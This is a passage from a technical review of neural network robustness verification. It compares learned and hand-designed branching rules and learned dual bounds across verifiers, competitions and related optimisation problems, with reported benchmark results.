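The branching network passes information forwards and backwards through the classifier's graph, as the bounding network does, but each neuron starts with different features. These include its limits $l$ and $u$, its bias, its values in the solution of the linear program, and the height of the upper line at zero, $-lu/(u-l)$. This height is the largest error that the triangle relaxation can make at that neuron. After two rounds of passes, the network gives each neuron $j$ a score $s_j$, and the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score.

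Many candidates are about equally good, and learning their exact order would be wasted effort. Lu and Kumar therefore sort the candidates into ten classes by improvement score, and compare only candidates from different classes. If $c_j$ is the class of neuron $j$ and $K$ is the number of pairs with $c_j > c_i$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c_j > c_i} \max\big(0,\; 1 - (s_j - s_i)\big).$$

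A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better neuron's score is at least 1 higher than the other's. If the better neuron scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.6, the pair adds 0.6. The loss depends only on the differences between scores.

On the validation examples, 83.1% of the network's choices had an improvement score above 0.9. If the network's choice scores below 0.2, the verifier also tries the neuron that BaBSR would choose and keeps the better split. BaBSR is a hand-designed rule by Bunel and colleagues that uses one backward pass to estimate how much each split would change the bound. On average, the verifier used the network's choice for 93% of splits on Base, 95% on Wide and 96% on Deep, but on one Base property it used BaBSR's choice for 65% of splits.

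### Results of imitating strong branching

Lu and Kumar compared the network with BaBSR, using the same linear programming solver for the bounds. With a one-hour limit, the network reduced the average time per property on Base from 1,588 to 753 seconds. With a two-hour limit, it reduced the average from 4,137 to 2,368 seconds on Wide and from 4,016 to 2,309 on Deep. They had trained the network only on easy Base properties. Each decision took the network about 0.02 seconds on Base, where one linear program took about 1.1 seconds, so almost any reduction in the number of splits saved time.

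The test set probably exaggerates the improvement over BaBSR, because BaBSR's time limit set the difficulty of the properties. The same properties may be easier for a different rule simply because they were not selected to be hard for it. This selection can't explain the whole improvement, since Gurobi's own integer programming solver was slower than BaBSR on average on all three classifiers.

Some of the network's features come from solving a linear program, a step that faster bounding methods avoid. On 50 hard Base properties, BaBSR took 2,467 seconds on average and the full network took 1,026. A network trained without the linear-program features took 1,341 seconds, so the remaining features accounted for most of the time saved.

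Lu and Kumar also kept training the network during verification. Whenever BaBSR's choice replaced the network's, they took one small gradient step that raised the score of the neuron BaBSR chose relative to the one the network chose. This lowered the average time on hard Base properties from 1,577 to 1,369 seconds and on easy ones from 273 to 209. The step needs no extra labels because the verifier has already tried both splits.

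### Reinforcement learning and policy search

Strong branching evaluates only one split ahead, so a network that imitates it perfectly may still choose splits that turn out badly. Reinforcement learning can in principle avoid this by using the size of the whole search as its training signal. Swisa and Katz applied this approach to Marabou, a verifier that combines logical reasoning with linear constraints.

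One method learns to branch using a form of Q-learning, in which a network estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. An action is a choice of which neuron to split and which case, on or off, to explore first. The network's inputs include each neuron's bounds, its scores under existing splitting rules, the depth of the search, and the number of undetermined neurons.

The reward is a penalty that arrives when the search below a split is complete. If $k$ neurons were undetermined before the split and the search below it used $n$ splits, the reward is

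$$R = -\frac{n}{2^k - 1}.$$

The denominator is the number of splits in a full binary tree of depth $k$. With three undetermined neurons, a search that ends after one split gets −1/7, and one that uses all seven gets −1. Dividing by the size of the full tree is meant to make penalties comparable at different depths. But with 40 undetermined neurons, even a search with a million splits would get a penalty of only about one millionth. The signal is therefore weakest near the start of the search, where a bad choice can waste the most time.

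Learning purely by trial and error took too much computation and did not speed up verification. Swisa and Katz therefore began with demonstrations from existing rules. For the first 5,000 steps, the loss combined the Q-learning objective with a term for imitating the demonstrated choices. For the next 40,000 steps, the network made its own choices and the imitation term gradually lost weight. The demonstrations take much less computation to produce than strong branching labels because the rules that generate them are fast. Training took about two hours per network.

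The experiments used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. One set of queries covered four safety properties on all 45 networks. The other asked whether one network's advice stays the same when its inputs change slightly. The limit was one hour per query, and every method used the same rule for the first three splits:

| Splitting rule | Safety: average time | Safety: timeouts | Robustness: average time | Robustness: timeouts |
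|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 693 s | 23 of 170 | 328 s | 122 of 2,970 |
| Polarity | 771 s | 27 | 349 s | 144 |
| BaBSR | 776 s | 25 | 377 s | 176 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 1,347 s | 63 | 750 s | 563 |

Polarity favours neurons whose limits are balanced around zero, and Pseudo-Impact favours neurons whose earlier splits had large effects. Swisa and Katz report time savings of 5.9% to 56.2% for the learned rule, but the largest saving is over Pseudo-Impact, by far the weakest rule. Compared with Polarity, the learned rule saved 10% on the safety queries and 6% on the robustness queries. It used slightly more solver iterations than Polarity on both sets, so the time savings did not come from fewer iterations.

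Training is short enough that even small time savings per query could make up for it. If the two hours include generating the demonstrations, the time saved relative to Polarity would match the training time after about 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries. The evidence for transfer is limited, though, because Swisa and Katz trained a separate network for each set of queries and left networks with other architectures and input sizes to future work.

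Anderson and colleagues (2019) instead tuned verification policies by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next settings to try. It needs only a measure of how well each setting worked, not gradients or correct decisions to imitate. But it becomes difficult with many settings, so the policy has to be simple. Lu and Kumar object that such methods rely on hand-designed features or prior assumptions and don't exploit the structure of the classifier.

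### What a mistake costs, and what transfers

Apart from bugs and rounding errors, a bad split, like bad multipliers, can only slow the verifier down, not produce a false proof. Whichever neuron the verifier chooses, the two halves together contain every picture in the original problem.

Bad splits may add more work than loose bounds. A loose bound on one subproblem usually leads to extra splits below it, but running the solver longer can often tighten the bound. An early split on an unhelpful neuron leaves two subproblems nearly as hard as the original. Lu and Kumar found that a few poor choices early or midway through a search could greatly increase the total number of splits. The new subproblems also tend to have features similar to the original's, so the network is likely to select another unhelpful neuron, which is why the fallback checks every split.

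The two kinds of training also differ in how closely the training signal matches the goal. The bounding network trains directly on the bound. The branching network trains on a ranking loss, which is a proxy for the improvement score, which is itself only a proxy for the length of the remaining search. However, a slightly tighter bound helps branch and bound only if it helps finish a subproblem, whereas avoiding a split always saves work.

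Like the bounding network, the branching network transferred from Base to the larger classifiers without retraining. Its time savings fell, however, from 53% on Base to 43% on Wide and Deep. Lu and Kumar assume the bounding method stays the same, because the branching network's features depend on it. Jaeckle and colleagues trained a new branching network before combining it with their bounding network.

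### Combining learned branching with learned bounding

Jaeckle and colleagues tested both networks on the same properties, separately and together. With a one-hour limit, the average times were:

| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 1,588 s | 2,918 s | 3,007 s |
| Linear programming | Branching network | 753 s | 1,818 s | 1,967 s |
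| Supergradient ascent | BaBSR | 277 s | 624 s | 242 s |
| Bounding network | BaBSR | 220 s | 514 s | 215 s |
| Bounding network | Branching network | 131 s | 269 s | 76 s |

On Base, learned branching cut the time by 53% and learned bounding cut it by 21%, but these percentages have different baselines. The branching comparison used Gurobi, with one CPU core per property. Gurobi solved every linear program to optimality, taking more than a second for each, so the total time depended mostly on the number of subproblems. The bounding comparison used a GPU that processed hundreds of subproblems together, averaging about 0.03 seconds per subproblem. Supergradient ascent had therefore already removed most of the running time before the bounding network was added.

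The last three rows of the table give a fairer comparison, starting from supergradient ascent with BaBSR. On Base, switching to the bounding network saves 21%, and then adding the branching network saves another 40%. The two steps save 18% and 48% on Wide, and 11% and 65% on Deep. Learned branching contributes more than the bounding network on all three classifiers, even with fast bounds.

The table doesn't include supergradient ascent with the branching network, so it doesn't show how much the bounding network adds once the splits are good. It might add less, because good splits leave fewer subproblems to bound, or more, because the branching network in the last row was trained with the bounding network's bounds.

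As with learned bounding alone, most of the gain came from hard properties. On Base, adding learned branching to learned bounding lowered the average time from 666 to 367 seconds on hard properties, from 79 to 58 on medium ones and from 47 to 37 on easy ones. The median over all Base properties fell from 64 to 54 seconds. Timeouts fell from 2.9% to 1.5% on Base, from 10.2% to 5.0% on Wide and from 2.8% to 0.4% on Deep.

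### A hand-designed rule that beat the network

De Palma and colleagues asked whether a better hand-designed rule could do the same job without training. Their rule, filtered smart branching, is a cheap version of strong branching:

1. One backward pass gives every undetermined neuron two rough scores for how much splitting it would help.
2. The rule keeps the best neuron in each layer under each score, and discards the rest.
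3. It tentatively splits on each remaining candidate and bounds both halves with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's method, keeping the tighter result.
4. It chooses the candidate whose worse half has the best bound.

The Base network has three ReLU layers, so the rule keeps at most six of its 3,172 neurons as candidates. Splitting these gives at most 12 subproblems, and the rule bounds each with one backward pass. Lu and Kumar instead solved about 280 linear programs per label.

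BaBSR's main score is high when splitting a neuron would greatly improve one half, even if the other half barely changes. De Palma and colleagues instead base their rough scores on the half that improves less, which favours splits that help both halves.

They compared the rules on about 100 properties per classifier, using the proximal solver for the bounds and the same GPU. They also retrained Lu and Kumar's network with this solver. Each entry gives the average time and the share of timeouts:

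| Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s, 20% | 524 s, 11% | 234 s, 4% |
| BaBSR with the changed score | 704 s, 17% | 300 s, 6% | 256 s, 4% |
| Branching network | 634 s, 14% | 275 s, 6% | 88 s, 1% |
| Filtered smart branching | 546 s, 12% | 247 s, 6% | 32 s, 0% |

Changing only the score captured most of the network's advantage on Base and Wide, but not on Deep, where the new score tended to choose neurons in early layers, so the verifier had to recompute bounds for more neurons after each split. Testing the best candidates with fast bounds solved this problem and beat the network on all three classifiers.

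De Palma and colleagues describe their rule as strongly competitive with the learned one. The test was reasonably fair to the network, since Kumar worked on both methods and the researchers retrained the network for the new solver. However, they left out learning during verification, which had previously given small gains. A network trained to imitate filtered smart branching, or one that replaced only its rough scores, might do better, but the comparison included neither.

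Their complete verifier, BaDNB, combines this rule with adaptive use of the proximal solver. On the small property sets, it averaged 309 seconds on Base, 166 on Wide and 11 on Deep. Jaeckle and colleagues report 480, 317 and 91 seconds using their two networks together on nearly the same sets. The hardware and implementations differ, but BaDNB was faster on all three classifiers and needed no training. β-CROWN was faster still, even with the basic splitting rule.

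### Using failed proofs to choose the next split

Hand-designed branching rules have continued to improve. The rule in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the picture at which a proof fails. Bound propagation gives a linear function of the pixels, and a simple formula gives its worst point within the box by setting each pixel to one of its two limits. The verifier runs the classifier on this picture, and if the classifier gets it wrong, the search ends with a real counterexample. Otherwise, the relaxation must be too loose at that picture, and the verifier looks for the neurons responsible.

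For example, suppose two neurons have equal influence on the output. The first has limits −2 and 18, and its input is 8 for the picture where the proof failed. The upper line gives 9, so the error is 1. The second has limits −4 and 4, and its input is 0 for the same picture. The upper line gives 2, so the error is 2. A rule based on the width of the limits would split the first neuron, although the second has twice the error.

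Li and colleagues combine this error with the neuron's influence on the relaxed bound, so that an error counts only if it helps make the proof fail. They added the rule to α,β-CROWN and report smaller searches and shorter running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The rule needs no training and almost no extra computation, because computing the bound already produces the linear function.

### Reusing work from earlier problems

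Another alternative to training is to reuse the results of earlier problems. This is safe for multipliers because, by weak duality, those found for one picture still give a valid bound for another. In the doubling example, the best multipliers for $x^{\text{nom}} = 0$ are (−1, 0.5). At $x^{\text{nom}} = 0.2$ they give a bound of 1.2, compared with 2.4 when the multipliers are set to zero and a best possible bound of 0.96. A verifier that copied the multipliers from the most similar earlier picture would therefore get most of the improvement in this case. Copying is a natural baseline for a trained verifier network, which also gets its multipliers from earlier problems.

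How well this works for real classifiers depends on how similar the problems are. Subproblems within branch and bound are very similar, which is why solvers start each one from its parent's multipliers. De Palma and colleagues tested one-pass bounds, which have no multipliers to carry over. With the BaBSR splitting rule, branch and bound using the better of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's bounds timed out on 66% of Base properties, 84% of Wide and 53% of Deep, compared with 20%, 10% and 3% for the proximal solver. De Palma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the reuse of multipliers, though the proximal solver also does more computation for each bound.

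In their solver comparison, Gurobi also reused work across the wrong classes of the same picture, starting each of the nine linear programs from the solution of the one before. The verifier can also share the neurons' limits across these classes, because the limits depend only on the classifier and the set of allowed pictures.

Sharing limits requires more care than sharing multipliers. Limits proved for one box also hold for any smaller box inside it, but may be false for a box that extends beyond it. Branch and bound can therefore keep the original limits after a split, because each half contains only some of the original pictures. De Palma and colleagues found that this saved time, even though fresh limits would be tighter. With limits computed only once, Base needed an average of 97,219 subproblems instead of 56,824, but the average time fell from 385 to 329 seconds on Base and from 18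 to 11 seconds on Deep.

### Learned components in competition

The annual verification competition shows which of these methods developers use in practice. In 2025 it had 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank the seven tools that completed it:

| Place | Tool | Main approach |
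|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with tuned slopes, branch and bound |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Clause learning combined with bounds on the network |
| 3 | PyRAT | Propagation of zonotopes, branch and bound |
| 4 | CORA | Propagation of zonotopes, splitting of inputs and neurons |
| 5 | NNV | Propagation of star sets |
| 6 | nnenum | Propagation of star sets at several levels of precision |
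| 7 | SobolBox | – |

Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. The teams' descriptions of the first six tools mention no trained network for bounding or branching. One of these tools could still contain one, but its team would probably have mentioned such an unusual component. α,β-CROWN, which won again in 2026, tunes its slopes separately for each problem. Its main addition in 2025 was a method that discards the parts of a subproblem already proved safe, which tightens the bounds on the rest.

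When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible or safe, its "clause learning" records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. This reuses experience, as machine learning from past problems does, but the rule follows logically from the current problem and needs no training data.

The scoring gives little reward for the kind of improvement learned components have achieved so far. In 2025, a correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and an undecided case scored zero. Faster answers earned no bonus, so a verifier that became 20% faster gained points only on cases where it would otherwise have timed out. On the OVAL benchmark, the bounding network reduced timeouts on Base by only 1.6 percentage points compared with supergradient ascent.

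The variety of benchmarks is another obstacle. The organisers weight all benchmarks equally by scaling scores so that the best tool on each gets 100 points. To raise the total score much, a learned component would have to work on many kinds of network, or its developers would have to train a separate version for each. The learned branching and bounding methods discussed here were tested on a few closely related architectures. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, emphasise that their tool runs on a wide range of competition benchmarks without tuning.

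## Dual bounds learned without labels in other optimisation problems

Researchers have tested verifier networks on only a few classifiers, but the training principle also applies to many problems in logistics, energy and statistics. The duals of these problems provide the two things it needs, a bound that holds whatever the network outputs and a gradient for tightening that bound. These problems are also good test cases because a conventional solver can often compute the best bound that any multipliers give, which lets researchers measure the optimisation gap directly.

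### Projection and completion

Predictor-verifier training avoids constrained duals, but *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024) shows how a network can output valid multipliers for them too. The method covers conic problems, a large class of convex problems that includes linear programs. The constraints in a conic problem require certain vectors to lie in a cone, a set that contains every non-negative multiple of its members.

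In one of their test problems, the task is to choose what fraction $x_j$ of each item to take, so that the total profit $p^\top x$ is as large as possible and the resources suffice, $Wx \le b$. Each resource gets a multiplier $y_i \ge 0$, which acts as its price. With the signs reversed to give an upper bound on profit, the dual bound is

$$g(y) = b^\top y + \sum_j \max\big(0,\; p_j - (W^\top y)_j\big).$$

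The full dual has two more multipliers per item, for the limits 0 and 1, and an equation that relates them to the prices. The network predicts only the prices. A projection then replaces any negative price with zero. Finally, a completion step computes the items' multipliers from the prices, using a formula that satisfies the equation and gives the tightest bound possible for those prices. The matching values in Lagrangian decomposition serve a similar purpose for a classifier's neurons.

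Suppose there are two items with profits 3 and 2, each of which uses one unit of a resource, and three units are available. Taking both items gives a profit of 5. A price of −1 would give

$$3 \cdot (-1) + (3 + 1) + (2 + 1) = 4,$$

which is below the true maximum and therefore false. The projection changes the price to 0, and the bound becomes 5.

Other cones need different projections. Moving the raw output to the nearest point in the cone gives a zero gradient over a whole region of raw outputs, which can slow training. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck therefore also describe a radial projection, which moves the raw output in a fixed direction until it reaches the cone. For a matrix that has to be positive semidefinite, this can mean adding a multiple of the identity matrix just large enough that no eigenvalue is negative. A verifier network for a semidefinite relaxation of a classifier could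 use the same step.

On nine sizes of the resource problem, the trained networks' average gap to the best dual bound ranged from 0.07% to 1.93%. The average gaps for DC3, an earlier general method that repairs broken constraints step by step, ranged from 20% to 275%. On a production planning problem with curved costs, the gaps were 0.23% to 1.03% for the trained networks and 71% to 87% for DC3, although the networks' worst single gap was 21.68%. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck also report that the networks were about a thousand times as fast as commercial solvers, but the networks ran on a GPU and the solvers on one CPU core.

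These duals are easy, however, because the resource problem has at most 30 multipliers to predict and the production problem has only one. A search that repeatedly narrows an interval could find a single multiplier in a few dozen evaluations, without training. A classifier can have thousands of multipliers, and on the resource problem the gap grew with their number. The method for keeping the bound valid should carry over to robustness certification, but the accuracy may not.

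### Integer and constraint programs

Duals with many more multipliers arise in integer programs, where some variables have to be whole numbers. Often a few constraints link parts that would be easy to solve separately. Demelas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, trained a graph network to predict multipliers $\pi \ge 0$ for these linking constraints, $Ax \ge b$. The bound on the minimum cost $w^\top x$ is

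$$LR(\pi) = \min_{x \in X} \; w^\top x + \pi^\top (b - Ax),$$

where $X$ contains the easier constraints. A smooth function that is always positive keeps the multipliers valid. If $\bar x$ is the solution of the separate parts, $b - A\bar x$ is a subgradient, and backpropagation carries it into the network's weights.

A linear programming solver first solves the continuous relaxation, which drops the whole-number requirement, and the network then predicts how far to move each multiplier from its value in the relaxation. The network also draws five random versions of its prediction. Each gives a valid bound, so the best one can be kept.

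Demelas and colleagues tested the method on designing transport networks and on assigning items to bins, with 1,600 training problems per dataset. The table gives the average gap to the best Lagrangian bound for four of the six datasets:

| Dataset | Relaxation's multipliers | Average over similar constraints | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design, one small network | 12.97% | 38.80% | 2.09% |
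| Network design, mixed sizes | 20.63% | 49.74% | 4.77% |
| Assignment, 100 items | 0.79% | 1.07% | 0.55% |
| Assignment, 400 items | 0.27% | 0.43% | 0.15% |

Much of this success depended on the relaxation's solution. Without it, the network's gaps on the two network design datasets were 20.26% and 23.78%, worse than those from the relaxation's own multipliers. For a classifier, a CROWN pass could provide a similar starting point, which the verifier network could learn to correct. This would be a promising change to the verifiers of Dvijotham and colleagues, which predict every multiplier from scratch.

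Starting from the network's predictions also made one solver faster. On the mixed-size network design problems, a bundle method, which steadies its steps with a quadratic penalty, took 34 seconds from zero and 16 from the prediction at the loosest tolerance, and 105 and 63 seconds at the tightest. An ordinary subgradient solver barely improved at the loosest tolerance, taking 275 seconds from zero and 272 from the prediction. Demelas and colleagues attribute this to its step sizes, which always begin at 1 however good the starting point is. The same could happen in robustness certification, where subgradient solvers are common, unless the solver takes smaller first steps from a learned start.

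Bessa, Dabert and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming*, applied the idea to problems with more general constraints, such as shift-scheduling rules. Each constraint gets its own copy of the variables, and the multipliers penalise disagreement between copies, much as Lagrangian decomposition does with two copies of each neuron's input. Computing the bound requires solving a separate subproblem for each constraint. These subproblems can be NP-hard, and the usual subgradient method solves all of them again at every step.

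Bessa and colleagues solved more instances of a knapsack problem and a shift scheduling problem than the usual method did, and cut the running time by more than half. The savings would probably be smaller for classifiers, because each solver step is already quick and avoiding one saves much less time.

### Messages that cancel in pairs

Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dual Bounds*, keep their bounds valid without projection. They work with probabilistic graphical models, which describe many variables by small tables of scores. The task is to find the most probable assignment of values, which is the one with the highest total score. Grouping the tables into clusters and maximising each cluster separately gives an upper bound on that score, but the maxima of two clusters may use different values for a variable they share.

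Their worked example has three clusters in a chain and variables that can be 0 or 1. The first cluster has a maximum of 7, with $x_1 = 1$. The second has a maximum of 8, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the third a maximum of 4, with $x_2 = 1$. The sum is 19, but no consistent assignment scores more than 17. Messages close the gap by moving score between neighbours:

- The first cluster gains 3 when $x_1 = 0$ and 2 when $x_1 = 1$. The second loses the same amounts.
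- The second cluster gains 2 when $x_2 = 0$ and 3 when $x_2 = 1$. The third loses the same amounts.

The three maxima become 9, 7 and 1, which add up to 17. Every gain has a matching loss, so the total score of any consistent assignment stays the same whatever the messages are. The network outputs only the amounts, and a fixed matrix adds each one to one cluster and subtracts it from the other. This construction plays the same role as weak duality does for a classifier. Vyas and colleagues also tried untrained networks and deliberately extreme messages. None of the 7,990 bounds, including those from trained networks, fell below the best possible dual bound.

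For training, they replace each maximum over $n$ scores $s_i$ with the smooth function

$$\tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i/\tau},$$

which is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most $\tau \log n$. One could smooth the dual objective for classifiers in the same way. The maximum for an undecided ReLU's input has three candidates, so with $\tau = 0.001$ and 3,172 undecided ReLUs, these terms would rise by at most 3.5 in total. That is too much for a certificate, which should use the exact maxima, but it might make training easier.

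The learned messages are mainly a starting point for JGLP, a standard solver that adjusts the messages between two clusters at a time. The table gives the average gap to the best dual bound over about 100 test problems per model, first when the solver starts from zero and then when it starts from the network's messages:

| Model | Before any step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
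| Bayesian network 12 | 0.872, 0.675 | 0.525, 0.304 | 0.065, 0.042 |
| Bayesian network 14 | 0.566, 0.626 | 0.305, 0.191 | 0.015, 0.013 |
| Segmentation 16 | 3.87, 1.52 | 1.88, 0.381 | 0.017, 0.0003 |
| Segmentation 19 | 0.734, 1.27 | 0.152, 0.110 | 0.0044, 0.0042 |
| Grid 26 | 14.01, 13.48 | 2.70, 2.71 | 0.036, 0.037 |

The benefit of the learned start ranges from large to none. On Bayesian network 14 and Segmentation 19, its average bound is initially worse than that of a start at zero, but better after ten solver steps. A verifier that kept whichever start had the better initial bound would therefore sometimes discard the better start. It would be safer to run the solver briefly from both and then compare the bounds.

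Vyas and colleagues also claim gains of up to six orders of magnitude, but the largest gain in this set of results is about 56-fold. The bigger figure probably comes from earlier runs with a faulty stopping rule. When the solver started from zero, the rule stopped it after one step on 250 of 1,498 problems. When it started from the network's messages, this happened on none.

### Imitating solutions or optimising the bound

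Vyas and colleagues compared training with and without solver labels on Bayesian network 12. They trained one network on the bound and another to match the solver's messages. The network trained on the bound improved on the starting bound in 94% of test problems, compared with 72% for the network trained on labels, which tended to output larger messages and sometimes overshot.

Imitation is also harder when many sets of multipliers are optimal, because a loss based on distance penalises every optimal set except the one the solver happened to return. As Demelas and colleagues note, all optimal sets give the same bound, so a loss based on the bound is the same for all of them.

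The tiny network with $a = \text{ReLU}(s)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(-s)$, where $s$ lies between −4 and 4, shows the effect. Bounding $-a - b$ from above with the lower lines $\alpha s$ and $-\beta s$ gives $4|\alpha - \beta|$. Every pair of equal slopes gives the true maximum, 0. Suppose the solver returned (0, 0):

| Predicted slopes | Squared distance from the label | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 |
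| (0.2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.8 |

Regression would prefer the second prediction, although only the first is optimal.

In the network design problem, the optimal multipliers are never unique. Each kind of goods has one multiplier per location, and the bound depends only on differences between locations. Adding the same constant, such as 10, to all of them leaves the bound unchanged, so labels are consistent only if the solver always fixes this constant in the same way. The averaging method in the table of integer programs, which did very badly on network design, also relies on solver labels. It takes each multiplier's mean over 20 similar constraints from the training set. Its poor result is weak evidence against labels in general, because the method predicts each multiplier separately, without accounting for the others.

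Labels can still save training time. Vyas and colleagues used them for a harder task, finding the most probable assignment that also keeps one or two other scores below a limit. They say that training on labels was cheaper there than training on the bound to comparable tightness. In a pilot on six models, they then trained without labels and measured how often the network's start was at least as good as zero after ten solver steps:

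| Model | Trained on solver labels | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network 9 | 75.2% | 97.6% |
| Bayesian network 14 | 100% | 100% |
| Segmentation 18 | 52.6% | 78.7% |
| Segmentation 19 | 7.2% | 46.4% |

The two networks tied on the other two models, which were grids whose starting bounds were already optimal. The pilot had only five test problems per model, each with 50 versions, and did not compare training times. It suggests that labels are unnecessary for good bounds, but training with them may still take less computation to reach acceptable ones. The case for labels should be weaker for classifiers, because the dual objective and its gradient take little computation.

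### Reusing the last solution

The task with limits produces long runs of similar problems. An outer loop adjusts a multiplier for each limit 100 times, and after each change the solver needs new messages. Vyas and colleagues compared four starting points: zero, a trained network with fixed weights, the correction that the solver found at the previous step, and a network that keeps training as it goes. After every step, this last network takes ten gradient steps on up to 20 recent problems. With two limits, the average gaps after ten solver steps were:

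| Model | Zero | Fixed network | Previous solution | Adapting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network 9 | 0.179 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Bayesian network 12 | 0.622 | 0.523 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Segmentation 14 | 0.828 | 0.832 | 9.49 | 0.083 |
| Grid 28 | 82.7 | 84.2 | 1,019 | 53.0 |

On the Bayesian networks, reusing the previous solution did about as well as the adapting network and needed no training. On the other two models, reuse did much worse than starting from zero, because the problem kept changing and the old messages no longer fitted. The fixed network gave little improvement in any row.

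Branch and bound for classifiers probably resembles the Bayesian networks more, since each split changes only one neuron and solvers already do well starting from the parent's multipliers. A learned start should therefore have to beat those multipliers, not just a start from zero. Combining the two may take some care, since Vyas and colleagues tried adding the previous correction to the adapting network's messages and did worse than with either alone on every model. The bounding network of Jaeckle and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from the parent's multipliers and learning only the steps.

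Better bounds after ten steps did not usually save time overall. Vyas and colleagues calculated how many problems would be needed to recover the training time, for a target gap of 0.01 and one limit. The fixed network saved time on only five of the 15 models in their main set. It needed between 3,215 and 26,968 problems to recover its training time on the four Bayesian networks, and about 1.5 million on one segmentation model. The adapting network never recovered its training time. On the models they timed, one round of adaptation took at least 63 milliseconds, while a solver step took between 1.6 and 131 milliseconds.

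Learning also can't help where the starting bound is already optimal, as on several grids and in the experiment closest to robustness certification. In that experiment, Vyas and colleagues used a linear classifier on 12-by-12 black-and-white patches from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and limited how many pixels could change. The starting bound was within $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ of the best dual bound, so the experiment could not test whether learned messages improve on it. In certification, learning has equally little to add for pictures that a single CROWN pass already proves robust.

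### New problem structures and generalisation

How far a trained network transfers depends mostly on its design. The networks of Vyas and colleagues work for one graph and one way of grouping it into clusters, and must be retrained if either changes. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck need a separate network for each problem size. The graph network of Demelas and colleagues accepts problems of any size. After training on problems with at most 120 kinds of goods on the larger transport network, it had gaps of 6.51% with 160 kinds and 7.62% with 200, about a quarter of the gaps from the relaxation's multipliers. The graph network for bounding classifiers also transferred, so a verifier network meant for several classifiers should probably be a graph network too.

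Even within one structure, a network has to give tight bounds on problems it has not seen. A standard argument gives a guarantee when all problems share one list of multipliers $\lambda$. Assume that the training problems are independent draws from the same distribution as future problems, and take one subgradient step of size $\eta$ on each of $n$ of them, starting from zero. Let $\lambda^*$ be the best shared list, $R$ its distance from zero, and $L$ an upper limit on the length of any subgradient. Because each bound $g_t$ is convex,

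$$\|\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|\lambda_t - \lambda^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,\big(g_t(\lambda_t) - g_t(\lambda^*)\big) + \eta^2 L^2.$$

Adding up the $n$ steps and choosing $\eta = R/(L\sqrt n)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(\bar\lambda)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(\lambda^*)\big] \;\le\; \frac{RL}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of the lists used along the way and $g$ is the bound on a new problem. The same argument works for a linear verifier, with $R$ and $L$ measured on its weights, because the bound is convex in those too. It fails for a verifier with hidden layers.

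For Lagrangian decomposition, the subgradient is the disagreement between two copies of each neuron's input, which can't exceed the width of the neuron's limits. In the doubling example the widths are 2 and 4, so $L = \sqrt{20}$. If the best shared multipliers were (−1, 0.5), $R$ would be $\sqrt{1.25}$ and $RL$ would be 5. Guaranteeing an expected excess of at most 0.1 would then take 2,500 training problems. For a classifier with 3,172 ReLUs, limits of width 1 and multipliers of size 0.1, the same calculation gives about ten million. The guarantee is too loose to guide practice, and it compares the result only with the best shared multipliers, which may be poor for many pictures.

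The assumption of one fixed distribution can also fail. Vyas and colleagues trained with constraint multipliers between 0 and 1, but with one limit, 36% of the multipliers at test time were above 1, and the largest was 36.1. The bounds stayed valid but became looser, so the researchers added adaptation. A verifier network could face a similar shift when $\epsilon$ grows or when branch and bound fixes many neurons.

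### Gaps and certificates

A small average gap is less useful in robustness certification than in these other problems, because a certificate depends only on the bound's sign. Lowering a violation bound from 3 to 0.1 removes most of the gap but leaves the image uncertified, while lowering it from 0.01 to −0.01 certifies the image. The share of certified images therefore can't be inferred from an average gap of a few per cent.

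These studies also keep the optimisation problem fixed, whereas predictor-verifier training changes the classifier at every step. They therefore provide evidence about using a verifier network on a finished classifier, but not about whether learned multipliers help train a more robust classifier, which seems to be where the 2018 gains came from.
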